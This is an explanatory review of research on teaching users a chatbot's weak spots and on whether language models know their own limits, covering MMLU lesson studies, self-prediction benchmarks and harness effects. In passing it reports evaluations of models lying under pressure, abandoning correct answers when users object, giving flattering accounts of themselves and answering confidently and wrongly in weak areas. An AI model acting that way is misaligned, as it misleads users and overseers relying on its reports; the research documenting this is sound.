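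Part of the gain also came from questions that were not really about the model's weaknesses. The researchers had added five questions to which none of the lessons applied, and accuracy on these rose from zero to 63%. The right response seems to have been "uncertain", which participants had no way of knowing before the lessons. If these five were among each person's 20 questions and counted equally, they alone would have raised the average score by about 16 points, as much as the typical gain. Across the 14 academic subjects, weighted equally, the average gain was about 10 points. The lessons therefore probably taught people something about GPT-3.5, but less than the headline result suggests.

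### Misapplied lessons

The average hides large changes in both directions. The last column of this table gives the lesson participants most likely had in mind, based on the explanations Stringham and colleagues propose.

| Subject of the question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Lesson probably applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% | Global facts |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% | Mathematics |
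| Sociology | 33% | 67% | Sociology |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% | None |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% | Mathematics |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% | Mathematics |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% | Sociology |

Participants had learned that GPT-3.5 tends to do well on sociology, and many apparently assumed that this included moral dilemmas, which also concern how people treat each other. The model failed on the moral dilemma questions, but participants predicted this three times after the lessons, compared with 16 times before. The mathematics lesson caused the opposite mistake. Having learned that the model is weak at quantitative calculation, participants also expected failures in statistics and machine learning that did not occur.

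No lesson mentioned moral scenarios, statistics or machine learning. Results improved on every subject the lessons did mention, so people seem to have understood the rules but misjudged how widely they apply. Bansal and colleagues described the same over-generalised mental model in their assembly-line game, but there users formed it by guessing from a few errors, while here it came from a correct lesson.

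These mistakes are also the best evidence that the lessons had an effect. Practice alone would not make people so much worse at moral scenarios. Results on the computer science questions, which resembled none of the lessons, did not change. That is what one would expect if seeing a question a second time makes little difference.

Misapplied lessons about strengths are more dangerous than misapplied lessons about weaknesses. A user who wrongly trusts the model on moral dilemmas accepts errors she would earlier have caught, while wrongly doubting it on statistics only wastes time checking a right answer. If that user asked equal numbers of questions about sociology and moral dilemmas, the lesson on sociology would leave her worse off, because she would gain 34 points on sociology but lose 52 on the dilemmas.

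A developer could try to prevent this by teaching where a rule stops. IntegrAI uses cases from outside a region when it writes the description, but the lesson shows the user cases from inside it. A lesson on sociology could end with a few near misses, such as a moral dilemma, and ask the user whether the rule applies. The developer would first have to find likely near misses, perhaps by asking test users to sort a mixed set of questions and seeing which ones they misplace. Neither study tried this.

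### Choosing a measure of success

The two studies of the MMLU lessons reached opposite conclusions partly because they asked people to do different things. Stringham and colleagues argue that joint accuracy can fail to show that a lesson worked. Someone may realise that GPT-3.5 is likely to fail on a question about virology and still have no idea of the answer. Her final answer will probably be wrong whether she follows the model or guesses, so it won't show what she learned. Asking her only to predict the failure would. Mozannar and colleagues cite an earlier test of this kind, in which Chandrasekaran and colleagues used seven hand-picked examples to teach people about an AI that answers questions about pictures. Afterwards, people were better at identifying where the AI failed.

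However, Stringham's participants said whether they would use the AI, not whether it would be right. Like the novice with the wrens, a user who can only guess should follow a model that is usually wrong, as long as it is right more often than her guesses. If researchers expect her to avoid the model wherever it usually fails, they will count her sensible choice as a mistake. They could avoid this by asking participants, for each case, how likely the AI is to be right and whether they would use its answer. Comparing the replies would also show whether people's choices follow from their beliefs.

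Users' beliefs about an AI can become more accurate without improving their results. The controllers who had heard about the weakness in free flight adjusted their trust in the right direction but performed no better overall. Their training would have passed a test of prediction. Such a test would also miss lessons that help people for some other reason. The traffic-light lessons, for example, may have helped by encouraging people to consult the AI when they could not see well.

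Joint accuracy measures the result that matters to a patient or an employer, but detecting a small change in it takes a large trial. In the traffic-light experiment, individual scores varied with a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that much variation, a trial with 50 people per group has a good chance of detecting a gain of 5 or 6 points, but detecting a gain of 3 points would take about 170 per group. Most lessons can be expected to produce small gains. If a weak category makes up a tenth of all cases and a lesson raises accuracy there by 20 points, overall accuracy rises by 2 points, and a trial would need nearly 400 people per group to detect that reliably.

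Researchers can learn more from the same number of participants by including many more cases from the weak category than people would normally meet, along with similar cases just outside it. They can then report accuracy on each kind of case separately and use the real frequencies to estimate the overall effect. A lesson that raises accuracy by 20 points inside the category and lowers it by 5 on the similar cases does more harm than good if the similar cases are more than four times as common. An overall average from a small trial would probably show no effect, and researchers couldn't tell why from the average alone.

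The best measure also depends on what users can do when they decide not to rely on the AI. A radiologist can ask a colleague for a second reading, and a student can look up a fact, so knowing that the AI is likely to fail helps them even when they don't know the answer. Participants in an online experiment who may not consult anything have only their own knowledge. Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help people who rightly decide not to use a model for a task they cannot complete without it. A trial could let participants refer a limited number of cases to an expert, and researchers could record which cases they refer. Good lessons should then raise accuracy even among people who know little about the subject, because they would use their referrals on the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong.

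The experiments with GPT-3.5 and the traffic lights also tested people soon after the lessons. Mozannar and colleagues cite a study by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach in which a statement about a model's accuracy strongly affected people's trust at first, but much less once they had watched the model at work. The effect of a lesson about weak spots could fade in the same way, particularly if the weak cases are rare. A person who sees a hundred right answers before the first case covered by a warning may have stopped looking for it. Researchers could test this by assessing some participants immediately and others after several weeks of ordinary use.

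## Language models that describe their own limits

A user who has learned a system's weak spots in a lesson may have forgotten them by the time a weak case comes up. A chatbot could remind her at the right moment, because its replies can include comments on its own limits. Suppose she pastes in a wedding guest list and asks how many names are on it. She might see any of these statements:

| Kind of statement | Example | What it covers |
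|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | "This assistant can make mistakes." | Every answer |
| Hedge | "I'm not sure, but I count 143." | This answer |
| Refusal | "I can't give you a total." | This request |
| Statement about a kind of task | "I often miscount items in long lists." | Every request of that kind |

Only the statement about long lists is a behaviour description. The standing notice appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it can't help her tell them apart. The hedge is a confidence score in words. It may lead her to recount this list, but she learns nothing about the next one. The refusal prevents a wrong total, but she still has no total. She can conclude from the statement about long lists that she should count this list and later ones in a spreadsheet. A figure would make that statement more useful, since "often" could mean one list in ten or nine in ten.

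### Predicting success on a single task

A chatbot's warnings about itself are useful only if they are true, so it matters whether language models know anything about their own weaknesses. Most research has studied this at the level of individual questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, the probability that they would know it. The models did this well, and the skill partly carried over to other tasks, though their estimates matched the results less closely there.

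In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could do than for tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at estimating their chances, except in Anthropic's Claude family. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing the tasks they could do from those they couldn't, though most of them were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

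In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers, one at a time. Each job was a programming task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model could see how its earlier jobs had gone. Barkan and colleagues chose the jobs so that a model had an even chance of being able to do each one. A model that accepted every job, or a random half of them, would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the jobs it could do would average 50 cents per offer.

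All the models remained overconfident, even after repeated failures. Some, notably GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models, earned much more by the ninth offer because they had started to decline more jobs. They had barely improved at telling which jobs they could do, but being more cautious let them make better use of the limited judgement they had at the start. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites a similar finding by Cash and colleagues that language models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence based on past performance.

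Both experiments ran with the models' hidden reasoning switched off, because a model that reasons first can solve a short task before it estimates its chances. A third experiment allowed reasoning and used 499 multi-step software repairs. Models that reasoned were no better at predicting their success than models that did not, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

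### Predicting weak categories

A model could be fairly good at ranking single tasks and still be unable to name a category where it is weak. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested knowledge of categories directly in 33 models that accept images, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tests covered 13 kinds of visual task, such as counting objects, reading text and solving mathematical problems with diagrams. Before a model answered any test questions, it received a definition of one kind of task and two examples, and estimated how many of 100 new questions it would get right. Kim and Moon then compared these estimates with the models' accuracy on 12,855 questions.

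Of the 26 openly available models in this analysis, 23 overestimated their accuracy. On average, the 26 predicted 84% and achieved 72%. Some of the strongest commercial models underestimated their accuracy, including Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. GPT-6.1 Terra was almost exactly right overall, predicting 86% and scoring 87%. But it predicted its lowest score for finding details in high-resolution images, which was one of its best categories, at 94%.

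The order of a model's predicted accuracies across categories matters more than their overall level to a user who wants to know where to be careful. Kim and Moon took pairs of categories and checked whether a model had predicted lower accuracy for the one it was actually worse at, giving more weight to pairs with a large gap. The open models' predictions were right for 52% of pairs, close to chance. Using the average accuracy of the other open models instead identified the harder category 94% of the time. More accurate models predicted the order no better than less accurate ones. When the researchers asked a model directly which of two categories it would do better on, it chose correctly only 42% of the time.

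Self-predictions this poor can leave users worse off than no warning at all. Suppose a chatbot is 95% accurate on one kind of task and 60% on another, and a user who is 75% accurate on both gives it equal numbers of each. If she always accepts its answers, she gets 77.5% right. If it warns her about the kind it does badly and she does those tasks herself, she gets 85%, but if it warns her about the other kind and she does those instead, she gets 67.5%. With warnings that are right 52% of the time, she would average 76.6%, slightly less than with no warning. With warnings that are right 94% of the time, she would average about 84%.

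The models did no better at predicting a weakness similar to the one with the guest list. Kim and Moon asked 27 open models how accurately they would count different numbers of objects in pictures. As the number of objects grew, every model's accuracy fell more than the model had predicted. Twenty-two of the models predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. A chatbot built on one of these models would be unlikely to warn users about long lists unprompted.

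A model that did name its hardest categories might only be repeating what is hard for every model. To check for knowledge of itself, the researchers fitted two straight lines for each model. One predicts its actual accuracy *a* on each category from the other models' average accuracy *o*, and the other predicts its own forecast *p* from *o*. The score is the correlation between what the two lines leave unexplained:

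corr(*a* − *a*(*o*), *p* − *p*(*o*)),

where *a*(*o*) and *p*(*o*) are the values on the lines. The score is positive if a model tends to expect unusually good results in the categories where it really does do unusually well. It averaged 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.28, so it may be zero.

Results on text-only tasks are similar. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six tests, ranging from general knowledge to scientific programming. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered "yes". After adjustment for differences in overall accuracy, a model that answered "yes" was hardly more likely to succeed than one that answered "no" to the same question. A model's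 self-assessment predicted another model's success about as well as its own. Mathematics appeared to be an exception because the reasoning models were working out the problem before stating their confidence. A user can still use that confidence to judge the answer to her current problem, but not to predict in advance how well the model will do on problems of that kind.

Wang (2026) reports a more favourable result in *MIRROR*, a benchmark that tested 16 models in eight subject areas. The models had partial, better-than-chance knowledge of their weak areas, though some of this may be knowledge of what is hard for every model. They seldom acted on this knowledge. In tasks that combined two areas, they could answer, use a tool or pass the work on, but in their weak areas they answered anyway, and wrongly, 60% of the time. Showing them their own test scores made no significant difference.

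### Why self-knowledge is hard

A model's training text predates the model, so it can describe the failures of earlier models but cannot contain test results for the new one. A model's descriptions of itself may therefore reflect what it has learned about chatbots in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found signs of this when they asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, most of which concerned conduct, such as lying under pressure or giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves were no better than their predictions about "capable AI agents in general". Their predictions about themselves were more flattering, though, with rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for a generic AI agent.

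A developer can test the new model and then train it on the results. Kim and Moon did this with three models, then checked how well each forecast its own accuracy on categories left out of the training. Before training, the models overestimated their overall accuracy by 13 to 16 points, and afterwards they were within about two points. But when given pairs of categories, they still picked the one they were better at only 48% to 68% of the time. Models trained on another model's results learned about as much about which categories were hard as models trained on their own.

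Training a model to describe its abilities can also change them. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour and found that this altered the behaviour, so a trained model was partly describing how it behaved before the training. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, accounted for this by comparing each model's self-assessment with its abilities after training. They taught models to decide whether to solve a query or seek help, and found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outcomes, gave the best balance between accurate self-assessment and preserving problem-solving ability. The skill carried over to the new settings they tried. However, it applies to single queries, so a model trained this way might seek help with the right guest lists without being able to warn anyone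 about long lists in general.

A model's performance also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. A model plays through a *harness*, a program that passes it the state of the game, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations.

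The harness mattered more than how hard the model reasoned. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled with settings that retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

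The statement "I am unreliable at unfamiliar puzzles" could therefore be true of Astra in one product and false in another. A model's instructions may list its tools, but they may not describe how the harness handles its memory or how much difference that makes. Anyone describing a chatbot's limits has to test the whole product as users receive it.

### How users respond to warnings from a chatbot

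Even a true warning can fail to help. Users may ignore it, or they may avoid the chatbot, which reduces overreliance but doesn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A fall in overreliance alone doesn't show that a warning worked, because users may also reject more right answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user who used to accept every answer sees a warning and rejects 20. She answers those 20 questions herself and gets half of them right. If she chooses the 20 at random, she rejects about 16 right answers and four wrong ones, and her score falls from 80 to about 74. If she rejects 15 wrong answers and five right ones, her score rises to 85. She accepts fewer wrong answers in both cases, so researchers also have to count how many right answers people reject, or measure the joint accuracy of user and chatbot.

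An earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, did measure accuracy. 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When the engine's answers contained first-person hedges like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and gave more right answers. They seem to have improved by accepting fewer of its wrong answers, not just by avoiding its answers in general, though they still accepted some wrong ones. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

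Like any confidence score, a hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a chatbot hedges on everything, its hedges are no more informative than a permanent disclaimer.

General messages about language models can also affect how people use them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed some people a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and showed others no video. In the second of two studies, 604 participants then looked up facts using a language model's answers. Those who had watched the machine video, which explained how a model generates text, were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

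That looks more like vigilance than avoidance, because the effect concerned answers with a visible flaw. But a self-contradictory answer can still lead to the right conclusion, so relying on it less isn't necessarily an improvement. The video also didn't cover which subjects the model was weak on, so people could use what they learned only when an answer had a visible flaw. It wouldn't help them notice a wrong total for a guest list, for example, because nothing in the answer would show the mistake.

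Ibrahim and colleagues recommend several general warnings, including opening statements that explain a model's goals and limitations, and disclaimers or extra clicks that slow users down at important decisions. These may make users check more, but users still have to decide for themselves what to check unless a warning names a kind of task.

None of these experiments measured joint accuracy after a chatbot described its own weak categories. The self-prediction studies had no users, and those with users tested hedges or general messages. The closest evidence comes from the warnings about woodpeckers and hotel reviews, but those warnings were about simulated classifiers rather than chatbots.

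A trial with a chatbot could produce different results. Users may find a chatbot's silence about a task more reassuring than a missing on-screen warning, because people in conversation routinely draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves unsaid, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. A trial should therefore measure accuracy both on tasks the chatbot warns about and on those it doesn't. It could also compare true warnings with equally specific warnings about the wrong category of task. If both made people equally cautious on every task, the warning's content would not explain the change in their behaviour.

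### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version includes "Express uncertainty", a guideline reproduced in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are the rules that users and developers can most easily override. The Spec ranks the possible outcomes roughly from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

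This ranking covers hedges and refusals but not statements about a kind of task. Under this ranking, hedging improves the outcome when the answer is wrong and worsens it when the answer is right, so a model that cannot tell which of its answers are wrong and hedges at random will gain in some cases and lose in others.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for calibrated uncertainty and for acknowledging a lack of knowledge when relevant. It also lists knowing the limits of one's expertise among the standards of a good professional. That standard comes closer to a behaviour description, since expertise covers whole subjects. But a model that ranks its weak categories no better than chance cannot meet the standard just by being told to.

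These documents set goals and are not evidence of what a model does. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target, not a claim that the company's models already behave this way perfectly. Some training methods also work against the goal. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which human raters often preferred confident-sounding answers whether or not they were correct, and the automatic scoring that guides training tended to favour certainty over accuracy.

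### A model's own account and an external record

Instead of relying on a model's description of its own limits, one can compile a description from tests, using methods such as automated weakness profiling. Blandfort and Pawar compared several ways of predicting how a model would behave under different conditions. The table shows the correlation between predictions and results, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The right-hand column covers only their evaluation of ability, where the conditions are academic subjects.

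| Basis of the prediction | All evaluations | Ability by subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model's account of itself, with its past results | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Another model's analysis of the same past results | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| The model's account of itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
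| Average measured results of other models | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The model's past results were more useful when given to an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, than when given to the model itself. The most successful method did not query the model at all. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in ability by subject was specific to one model. A user who knows which subjects are hard for language models in general therefore already knows most of what she could learn from a model's description of its weak subjects.

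Kim and Moon applied the same comparison to a practical decision, in which a system hands its questions to a stronger one, category by category, starting with the categories where it forecasts its worst results. They scored the order from −1 (exactly wrong) through 0 (random) to 1 (best possible). Orders based on the open models' own forecasts scored 0.02, while orders based on other models' average results scored 0.84. For the three models that the researchers trained on the models' own results, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.59, still below the score from other models' averages.

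However, an average can mislead users about an unusual model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash remained far more accurate than other models when counting many objects. A general warning that AI systems miscount large numbers of objects would lead users of these two models to redo counts that the models had probably done well. Only tests of each model would show that the warning does not apply to it.

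A test that takes less work may find some of these differences. For each category, Kim and Moon gave a model five questions with no answer key and averaged the probability it assigned to the words of its own replies. These averages reflected the model's particular strengths and weaknesses better than its forecasts did, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.12 on the measure that removes shared difficulty. With more questions per category, the score rose to 0.36. Asking the model how confident it was after each answer gave only 0.13. A developer could use the probabilities to decide which categories to test first, but the correlation is too weak to use them as the figures in a behaviour description.

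Wang also tried using an external record to control the models. A separate program used each model's test scores to decide when that model had to pass work on, and confident wrong answers in weak areas fell from 60% to 14.3%. Much of that drop comes from how Wang counted failures, since work that a model passes on can't count as one. Whether people are better off depends on who receives the work and how well they do it.

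Developers can combine the two approaches by measuring the weak categories themselves and having the chatbot pass on the results. They could put the results in the chatbot's instructions, along with a rule to mention them when a request falls into a weak category. A finding by Kim and Moon suggests that models can relay such results. When a model saw 15 of its past answers in a category, each marked right or wrong, its forecasts mostly repeated the accuracy in that record, and the average error fell from 22 points to 12. Without the marks, the error fell only to 19, so most of the improvement came from the marks rather than from seeing the answers.

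The record would have to use terms that users understand. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what an accuracy of 85% on MMLU means to an everyday user, and propose simplified summaries of how a model can be expected to perform. For the guest list, a developer could measure how often the finished product miscounts lists of different lengths. The chatbot could then add to its answer that it miscounts, say, three in ten lists of more than 100 names, and suggest a spreadsheet.
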